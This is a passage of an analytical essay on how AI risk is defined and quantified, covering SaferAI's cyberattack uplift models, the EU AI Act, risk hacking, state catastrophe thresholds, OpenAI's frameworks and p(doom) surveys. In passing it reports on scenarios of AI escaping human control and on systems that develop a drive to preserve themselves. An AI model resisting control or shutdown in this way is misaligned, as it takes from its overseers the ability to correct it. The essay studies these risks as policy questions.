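There is little evidence that any of these arrangements improves decisions or trust. Shrader-Frechette reports that in 1994 a National Research Council committee reviewed recent risk studies from the National Academy of Sciences, the institution that had recommended the Redbook's distinction, and found that the studies had not kept assessment and management sufficiently apart. This suggests that the distinction is hard to maintain, but it doesn't show whether agencies that maintain it make better decisions. Breyer's group was still only a proposal when Kunreuther and Slovic discussed it in 1997, so it had no record to judge.

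In support of public participation, Kunreuther and Slovic write only that empirical evidence suggests the siting guidelines have enhanced the "success" of a number of efforts. They give no figures, and the quotation marks around "success" are theirs. Success could mean that a company built its plant, that the neighbours were content or that nobody fell ill. Officials may also be more willing to offer a veto where they expect a community to agree, in which case those sites would have done better under any procedure.

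Kunreuther and Slovic also cite surveys in which people who distrust the managers of a risk are more likely to think the risk unacceptably high. Distrust may lead people to that judgment, or they may distrust whoever runs a plant they already fear. The correlation does not show that inviting residents to meetings would change either attitude.

Sensitivity analysis has a partial advantage, because arithmetic alone can show that a decision depends on one assumption and not on another. To test whether officials decide better after seeing the table, a researcher could give some councils only the first row and others all four, then compare which inspections they ordered, what they chose and whether residents trusted the result.

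## How AI risk models, thresholds and laws define the quantity

Assessors of AI risk have to make the same choices as assessors of reactors or dams, but with far fewer records. Researchers, lawmakers and AI companies have chosen differently, so "risk" can refer to three different quantities in a cyberattack model, a European law and a company's safety rules.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risks, published a method for estimating them in figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, borrow event trees, fault trees and expert estimates from industries such as nuclear power. When the danger comes from people who misuse AI, they multiply four quantities:

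expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

This is expected-value risk with the probability split into parts that someone can estimate separately. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, so the analysts keep only a few that are plausible and, for the most part, have happened before.
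2. Break each scenario down into the four quantities, and the attack into stages that must all succeed.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the harm to expect if attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. These are usually its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how much each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score. Murray and colleagues call the change "uplift".
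6. Run a simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from an expert's range and multiplies them, which produces a spread of possible totals instead of one figure.

An invented example shows how the uplift adds up:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
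| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $54 million |

None of the factors rises by more than half, but the damage is 2.7 times as high, and the marginal risk is $34 million a year. Small changes also multiply within an attack. If an attack has five stages and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 8%.

In the fifth step, experts imagine an AI system that solves a certain benchmark task more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with this system could write working malware. Nobody has measured how success on a benchmark task translates into successful crimes, so the whole calculation depends on these judgments.

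The method requires a chain of events that ends in a countable loss. Murray and colleagues believe it can also cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they make no such claim for biased decisions or lost jobs. A government that assessed only the harms that fit the method would leave those two out because they are hard to measure.

### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI and its collaborators tried the method on cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The indicators were two benchmarks, one of 40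 hacking puzzles and the other of 40 real software flaws.

The best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine risk models, with the largest increase for phishing. A system that could solve every task in both benchmarks would increase it considerably more. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single risk model required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, so the nine worked only on the model of ransomware against small firms. For the other eight models, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then looked through its answers for implausible values.

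Human experts and a language model both estimated values for the ransomware model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. These figures are multiplied together, so if all three were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the language model's, in places by more than a factor of ten.

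No records can show whether the human experts or the language model were right, and both made odd mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline. The language model sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system. Its estimates also showed an apparent fall in risk for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. Its explanation was that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall was an artefact of its narrower ranges, which cut off a few very high values in the baseline ranges and so lowered the average.

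This disagreement is about facts, since everyone was estimating the same damage in dollars. But a regulator who has to pick one of the two totals today must decide whether it is worse to underestimate or overestimate the damage.

### What a figure in dollars leaves out

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks can cause psychological, reputational and physical harm, and even deaths. They count only economic losses "for simplicity".

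Suppose one attack costs an online clothes shop $2 million, and another costs a hospital $2 million and delays treatment so badly that two patients die. The attacks are equally bad if measured in dollars of economic loss. An assessor could include the deaths by giving each a price. At $10 million per death, the hospital attack would be eleven times as bad as the shop attack. But the assessor cannot get that price from crime statistics, just as Inhaber could not work out from accident records how many working days a death was worth.

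A total in dollars is also the same whether a bank loses $1 million or a hundred families lose $10,000 each. It may leave out most of the harm from espionage, because a government that loses military secrets may pay little to repair its computers.

The figure also depends on assumptions about how people behave. In the models, attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, either because they have got round its safeguards or because they have modified a downloadable model, and victims adopt no new defences. Both assumptions raise the estimate. The treatment of extreme losses probably lowers it, because an expert who gives a range around the average may not think of a very unlikely but very costly attack. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion attack, for example, adds $100 million to the expected yearly damage. SaferAI's researchers recommend modelling such extremes separately.

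The figures are still useful because people can test and correct them. A company's claim that its model might "significantly" help criminals is hard to prove wrong, but if the company predicts ten times the damage and the damage hardly changes, it has to look for the mistake. An expert who thinks a total is too high can point to a specific input, such as the number of attackers, and explain why. A risk model that covers the whole attack can also show that several abilities are dangerous in combination even when none of them is alarming alone.

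The test against real damage is limited because AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time, which Murray and colleagues admit makes cause and effect hard to separate. They hope to predict the results of experiments in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Such experiments could correct the probabilities, but not the decision to measure harm in dollars.

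### The European Union's definition

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk as the "combination" of a harm's probability and severity. It covers harms to health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom of expression. The Act bans systems whose risk it treats as unacceptable, imposes duties on high-risk systems, and leaves most others unregulated.

The definition resembles the expected-value formula but does not specify multiplication. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that "combination" can mean several things. A regulator can multiply probability by severity, or consider one before the other. It can first set aside every system whose possible harm is mild and consider probability only for the rest, or first set aside every system that seldom does harm and then consider severity.

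Suppose that severity runs from 0 to 100, and that regulators use these rules:

- **Product:** a system is high-risk if probability times severity is above 5.
- **Severity first:** it is high-risk if severity is at least 50, unless the probability is below 1 in 10,000.
- **Probability first:** it is high-risk if the probability is at least 10%, unless severity is below 5.

The systems and their figures are invented, and each probability is one person's chance of harm in a year.

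| System | Probability | Severity | Product | Severity first | Probability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feed that lowers users' mood | 60% | 10 | High-risk (6) | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Face recognition that leads to wrongful arrests | 1% | 90 | Not high-risk (0.9) | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Exam marking that costs students university places | 20% | 60 | High-risk (12) | High-risk | High-risk |

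The three regulators could agree on every probability and severity and still classify the feed and the face recognition differently. Each regulator's rule is a "combination" of probability and severity, so the definition alone does not show which regulator is right.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the rest of the Act implies that severity should be considered first. The Act bans live face recognition by police in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how often it leads to harm. The list of high-risk uses also starts from serious effects, and a company can then argue that its own system poses no significant risk.

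They add that the Act weighs harm against a system's purpose and the costs of regulating it. For example, it bans software that infers employees' emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. They present this balancing as an interpretation of "combination" in the Act's definition of risk, but that definition mentions only probability and severity. It seems clearer to say that the Act's categories depend on risk and other factors. An employee may lose as much privacy to a medical system as to a banned one, and the difference is whether the loss is justified. Calling a system "high-risk" is then partly a judgment about whether its risk is acceptable, which the standard account of risk assessment would leave to a separate stage.

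### A scale for fundamental rights

The loss of a right is harder to quantify than lost working days. In its 2021 assessment of the Act's likely effects, the European Commission said it could not quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts do award money for violations, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully sending his personal data to another country. But the award does not show that privacy is worth €400, and it is hard to see what sum would correspond to damage to democracy.

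Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case. Ranking avoids putting a monetary value on harms, but ranks can't meaningfully be multiplied by probabilities. For example, system X might have a 30% chance of a medium harm and system Y a 15% chance of a high one. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, X has the larger risk, at 0.6 against 0.45. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, Y has the larger risk, at 15 against 3, even though both scales put the harms in the same order. This is less of a problem for a severity-first rule, because a regulator only has to decide which harms are above the severity threshold, although someone still has to set that threshold.

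### Risk hacking

Companies make many of these choices themselves, since the Act relies on them to assess their own systems and the Commission has not prescribed a way to calculate risk. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation gives its system a low risk classification.

If a tool that scores job applications wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000 because of their ethnic background, the company can accurately report a 0.1% probability of harm. If the tool scores two million applications a year, it is equally accurate to report that it wrongs about 2,000 people a year, or that the probability that it harms somebody during the year is practically 100%.

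A company also has a reason not to look for harm if it treats probability as the share of recorded cases in which harm occurred. If it has recorded no harm, it can report a probability of zero, and it is more likely to find no harm if it checks fewer uses. Even if 1% of uses caused harm, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 300 uses.

Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating risk under several interpretations, which would show the 0.1% and the 2,000 people side by side. This would make hacking harder, but regulators would still need a rule for classifying a system that is high-risk under one interpretation and not under another. Ideally, they would choose that rule before knowing which companies it would favor.

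The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models also lets developers choose the format in which they report a risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), they may use a word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or ranges of probability and of damage in euros. A regulator could add up or compare risks reported as ranges, but could not easily compare them with another company's "moderate".

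### How many deaths make a catastrophe

American state laws on advanced AI define harm in terms of deaths, injuries and dollars, which avoids the problem of measuring rights. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

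OpenAI has two definitions of its own. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, to comply with laws such as California's. The April 2025 version of its older and more ambitious *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm".

| | People | Money | Must it be a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
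| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Yes |
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |

An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California's law but would fall short of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, and that it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention. But an official who read that a model posed no risk of "severe harm" could easily think this ruled out an attack that killed 500 people.

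The limits also put deaths and money on one scale. If 50 deaths and $1 billion are equally bad, a death counts as $20 million. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, a death counts as $100 million. The drafters may only have wanted two round numbers that each sounded catastrophic, without meaning to put a value on a life, but the limits will still determine which events companies plan for.

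### What the single-incident condition excludes

Suppose criminals use an AI model to run 2,000 separate frauds and steal $1 million each time. The victims lose $2 billion in total, but no single incident comes near $1 billion. Similarly, if a chatbot's advice contributes to 200 suicides in different towns, no incident kills more than one person. Under a single-incident rule, neither pattern counts as a catastrophe, however well documented.

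The damage per incident also depends on what counts as one incident. SaferAI's researchers distinguish a campaign, in which an attacker may send thousands of messages, from an attack on one target. If one piece of ransomware spreads to 500 hospitals and costs each $3 million, the damage per incident is $1.5 billion if the whole campaign counts as one incident and $3 million if each attack does.

SaferAI's models estimate the average yearly damage from all attacks of a certain type, while the state laws define risk by whether a single event could exceed a limit. That average could rise from $5 billion to $10 billion without any attack large enough to meet the legal definition. It could also stay almost unchanged while the chance of a single enormous attack doubled.

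A legislature that wants a narrow law can reasonably limit it to catastrophes, because large events may overwhelm hospitals or insurers, and ordinary laws on fraud and product safety already cover many small harms. But such a law excludes small accidents entirely, while the sloping limits some countries set for industrial accidents still count them and only give them less weight. Under a single-incident rule with a limit of 50, an accident that kills 50 people does not count and one that kills 51 counts fully.

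Political harm fits these definitions worst. Influence operations might change an election through millions of small contacts, with no deaths or property damage. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has set no detailed levels for it and calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but under this approach nobody has to state in advance how much manipulation would be too much.

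### Capability as a stand-in for risk

A risk threshold for AI might prohibit a model from adding more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. American aviation has a comparable rule, under which a failure that would prevent a safe landing may happen at most once in a billion flight hours.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung thought in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the direct basis for deciding whether to release a model. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out which abilities would be dangerous, and base most decisions on tests for those abilities. They expected risk thresholds to be used more directly if the estimates improved, and thought regulators should eventually set the thresholds.

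Companies have mostly adopted the tests without the risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers usually define levels of ability that trigger safeguards, and use these levels as a proxy for risk without stating how likely or severe the harm is. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding also makes SaferAI's figures for the "best" AI systems out of date, since they describe what attackers could use a year earlier.

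OpenAI's findings about Astra are not enough to estimate how many people it is likely to harm, because risk depends on who can use a model as well as on what it can do. The same model may prevent more attacks than it causes if only a hundred vetted security firms can use it, but if anyone can download it, criminals will have it too.

There are still strong practical reasons to test abilities. A company can test a model before anyone has misused it, whereas an estimate of the damage may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It is also reasonable to take precautions once a model passes an ability threshold, just as a laboratory locks up a dangerous virus without first calculating how many people would try to steal it. The threshold works less well for deciding whether the precautions are enough, because that depends on how much danger remains.

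The company also has to decide how much evidence it needs. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This makes it less likely to miss a dangerous model but more likely to restrict a harmless one, so the choice depends on a judgment about which mistake is worse. OpenAI has been less clear about safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, called the standard for models at the "High" level "super vague" and said nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework again.

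### Riskier than what?

Many developers report how much risk a model adds rather than the total risk. The amount added depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found several in use: what people can do unaided, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and competitors' models. SaferAI compares attackers who use AI with attackers who get no useful help from it. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has its model with one who has every tool available in 2021.

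Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack was 1% in 2021, and each new model raises it by 0.3 percentage points. A company may release a model only if it adds less than 0.5 points to the baseline. If the baseline is the newest model already on the market, every release passes, and after ten releases the chance is 4%. If the baseline is fixed at 2021, the second release fails, because the total increase is then 0.6 points. With a moving baseline, the total can rise steadily without any company reporting a large increase, a danger Ziosi and colleagues discuss as the "boiling frog".

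Comparing a model with its competitors can be an evasion, but a company deciding about a single release has good reason to do it. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another may prevent very little harm. The 2021 baseline has the opposite fault, because using it can count help that criminals could get elsewhere as risk from the model.

The two baselines fit different questions, like those the state and the residents asked in Chester. A public authority needs to know the total risk as well as each company's increment, because only it can limit all the companies at once. Each increment may be small only because the other companies have released similar models, also on the grounds that their increments were small.

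Competition between countries can have the same effect. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that talk of an AI arms race is lowering safety thresholds, especially for military uses. They point out that societies decided through law and public debate how much danger to accept from nuclear and defence systems, and engineers still assess such systems against those limits. No comparable agreement exists for AI. In their view, AI companies and some AI safety organisations have instead used loosely defined terms and tolerances that reflect the supposed race and speculative threats to human existence. They call this "safety revisionism" and warn that it could weaken the national security it is supposed to protect.

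Their argument is most convincing where a limit already exists. If an aircraft component may fail only once in a billion flight hours, a language model doing the same job should not get a looser limit because a rival country is also building language models. The argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which never had an agreed limit to relax. Company rules have also not always become looser, since OpenAI said that Astra's new classification required stronger safeguards.

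Someone who defends a looser limit by pointing to a race with a rival predicts that the rival will build the system anyway and that falling behind would be dangerous. Evidence about the rival could support or undermine that prediction. But they also claim that avoiding this danger justifies exposing people to a less reliable system, which no estimate of the rival's progress can establish.

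## What a probability of AI catastrophe leaves open

Public debate about AI often focuses on "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Unlike SaferAI's dollar totals, these figures don't measure severity, so they look like plain estimates of fact.

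A probability of AI catastrophe has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as a catastrophe, what period the estimate covers, what governments and companies are assumed to do during that period, and whose judgment it is.

### Event, date, policy and judge

A recent survey shows how much these details matter. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a standing panel of AI experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. That would now mean over 800 million deaths. The panel had 339 members when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced it. These were the median answers:

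| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050. A journalist could therefore accurately report that experts put the risk of an AI disaster at 0.08%, 10% or 62%.

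Assumptions about policy can change the estimate as much as the date does. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an earlier survey of people who work on AI safety and governance. Their median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe in the next 50 years was about 5%, but it rose to about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent one. The 5% is therefore not a reason to neglect prevention, because it already allows for prevention efforts.

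In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), a reader makes the same point about asteroids. If people were certain to deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but they would still have to deflect it. The reader adds that a forecaster can leave out what people do when estimating the risk from an asteroid, but AI exists only because people build it. Companies also make their products controllable for commercial reasons, so it is unclear what "no prevention" would mean for AI.

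The estimate also depends on whom researchers ask. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, gave 0.38%. Which group is more accurate is a factual question, but neither has a record of forecasting extinctions.

### Which outcomes belong together

A forecaster can state the date, the policy and the source of a probability without judging what matters. Choosing the event is different. Suppose she considers three outcomes, no two of which can both happen:

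| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1% |
| People survive, but AI permanently takes every important decision | 6% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies, and the survivors recover | 3% |

A forecaster can truthfully give the probability of extinction as 1%, of extinction or permanent loss of control as 7%, of mass death as 4%, and of at least one of the three as 10%. No discovery about AI would show which of these is the probability of "catastrophe", because that depends on which outcomes are bad enough to count. Someone who thinks people could live well under benevolent machines may leave out loss of control. Others may consider it about as bad as extinction because they think a life without self-government is hardly worth having.

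Researchers who write survey questions have to make this choice too. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The group explains in its *FAQ* that it wanted to cover any scenario that is effectively the end of humanity. It concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents give is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

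MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* groups outcomes even more broadly. For this 2026 study, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. If organisations took no new precautions, the experts' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, it was still above 10% for five. In a University of Queensland press release (2026), one of the researchers called the estimates "incredibly worrying".

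They may well be, but a reader could still misunderstand them. The MIT study puts $100 billion of damage in the same category as a million deaths, so a reader could think mainly of the deaths when an expert may have expected only the financial losses. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same amount of damage in a category with 50 deaths. Like the limits in California's law, these pairings imply a price for a death, $100,000 in the first study and $2 billion in the second.

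### A narrower event with a higher probability

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the wording of three questions about extinction or similar disempowerment. Each respondent received one at random. The last column comes from the journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

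| Cause of the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row is odd because respondents gave a higher probability to AI ending humanity through loss of control than to AI advances ending humanity in any way. Loss of control is only one of those ways, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should have similar opinions.

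The medians exaggerate the difference. Many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median doubled when the share answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, passing half. The means are only about three points apart. Even so, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one comparison in a hundred, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. The words "inability to control" may have brought a specific disaster to mind and made it seem more likely.

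The gap between mean and median matters more for a headline. A minority gave very high answers to the first question, so a headline could use the median and say "researchers see a 5% risk", or use the mean and say "researchers see a 16% risk".

Some critics think the whole survey is slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded, so worried researchers could have been overrepresented. But the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so overrepresentation is unlikely to explain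 the result.

The 5% estimate may not be accurate. In another study, college graduates gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when they saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly, and notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures.

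### Why people disagree

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ so much. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, but did not ask for probabilities. The answers formed two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that people can always switch it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

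The first group knew less about research on AI safety. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the worry may come first, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about 10% of those he emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which he did the study.

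Field also gave each participant one of four short articles, three of them about the dangers of technology, and detected no significant effect on their views. Views did shift at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, where Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections for most of an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that among the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event, the mean probability given to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

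The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, although 54 of the 89 people did not change their answers. Of the rest, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Among the 15 with little prior knowledge, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up.

These people chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and may have felt some pressure to agree with it. There was no comparison group, and the speaker is a co-author of the study. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which AI Impacts' question did not, so the audience's 50% and the researchers' 5% are partly answers to different questions. The study gives some evidence that an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates, but no evidence about whether the new estimates are better.

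Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to separate disagreements about values from disagreements about the world. They used language models to analyse long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's reasoning into premises, and a third reconciled their versions. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which the arguments clashed. If resolving one clash would also resolve another, only the first counted as a root disagreement.

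For existential risk, the root disagreements were:

| What the two sides disagreed about | Share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% |

The rest, about 4%, concerned definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what a good relationship is.

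The percentages are reported with more precision than the data support. The 7,526 conflicting pairs came from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so the same arguments recur in many pairs. Two human reviewers examined a sample of the extracted arguments and accepted nearly all of them, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements. Podcast guests also leave many of their values unstated, so the models had to infer them.

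The general result is still plausible, since few people dispute that extinction is bad. But Koçak and colleagues studied arguments about what AI will do, and people who agreed on that could still disagree about how much progress to give up for a small reduction in the danger.

### Whether policy should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to ignore probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to the people it affects, and that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability.

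An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of enormous asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones because physics connects the two, but no comparably reliable theory covers technology and politics. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgment, and they vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

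Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is very weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one perfect forecaster and another who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. They calculate that, with a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which is better. This assumes that the two forecast different events, few of them rare. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. But even an excellent record on a thousand floods and bank failures might be weak evidence of skill at forecasting the end of humanity.

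They still think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel.

AI Impacts answers that governments cannot avoid guessing, because every policy is implicitly a bet on the future. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that kills a million people. If the government values each life at $10 million, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the rule is worth its price when the probability p satisfies

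p × ½ × $10 trillion > $10 billion

which means that p is above 0.2%. A government that goes by expected value and rejects the rule is acting as if p were lower. It does not need a precise forecast, since 1% and 10% lead to the same decision.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that doing nothing requires no view of the danger. But it does not make the forecasts more reliable, and 0.2% is the value of p at which the decision changes, not an estimate of p. A government might also reject the rule because it could not justify the rule to the public, without having a view on whether p is below 0.2%.

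Narayanan and Kapoor point to the lack of similar past events and of a good theory, a problem with the evidence that would remain even if everyone had the same values. Their view that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions is a value judgment. Because of it, they examine reasons why forecasts may be too high and deliberately set aside reasons why forecasts may be too low. Someone who thinks companies must show that a technology is safe before exposing everyone to it would do the opposite with the same evidence.

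They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if the future is so uncertain. The question is fair because a claim that a policy increases the risk is also a forecast.

### Agreeing on the probability but not on the risk

In 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. Such a difference may arise partly because people have little feeling for small probabilities, but even people who understand a probability perfectly can disagree about how large a risk it represents.

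Suppose two people agree that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of killing 90% of humanity, after which the survivors would rebuild. One counts only deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. The other also counts the future lives each disaster would prevent, and assumes for the sake of argument that extinction would prevent 100 billion and the smaller disaster none.

| | Probability | Expected loss, counting people now alive | Expected loss, counting future people too |
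|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1% | 80 million | 1.08 billion |
| 90% die | 3% | 216 million | 216 million |

The first person thinks the partial disaster is the larger risk, while the second thinks extinction is five times as large a risk. They could both accept every probability in the table and still disagree about how a government should spend its money. Better forecasts might change the 1% and the 3%, and better demography might change the 100 billion, but neither could show whether a life that never begins should count as a loss.
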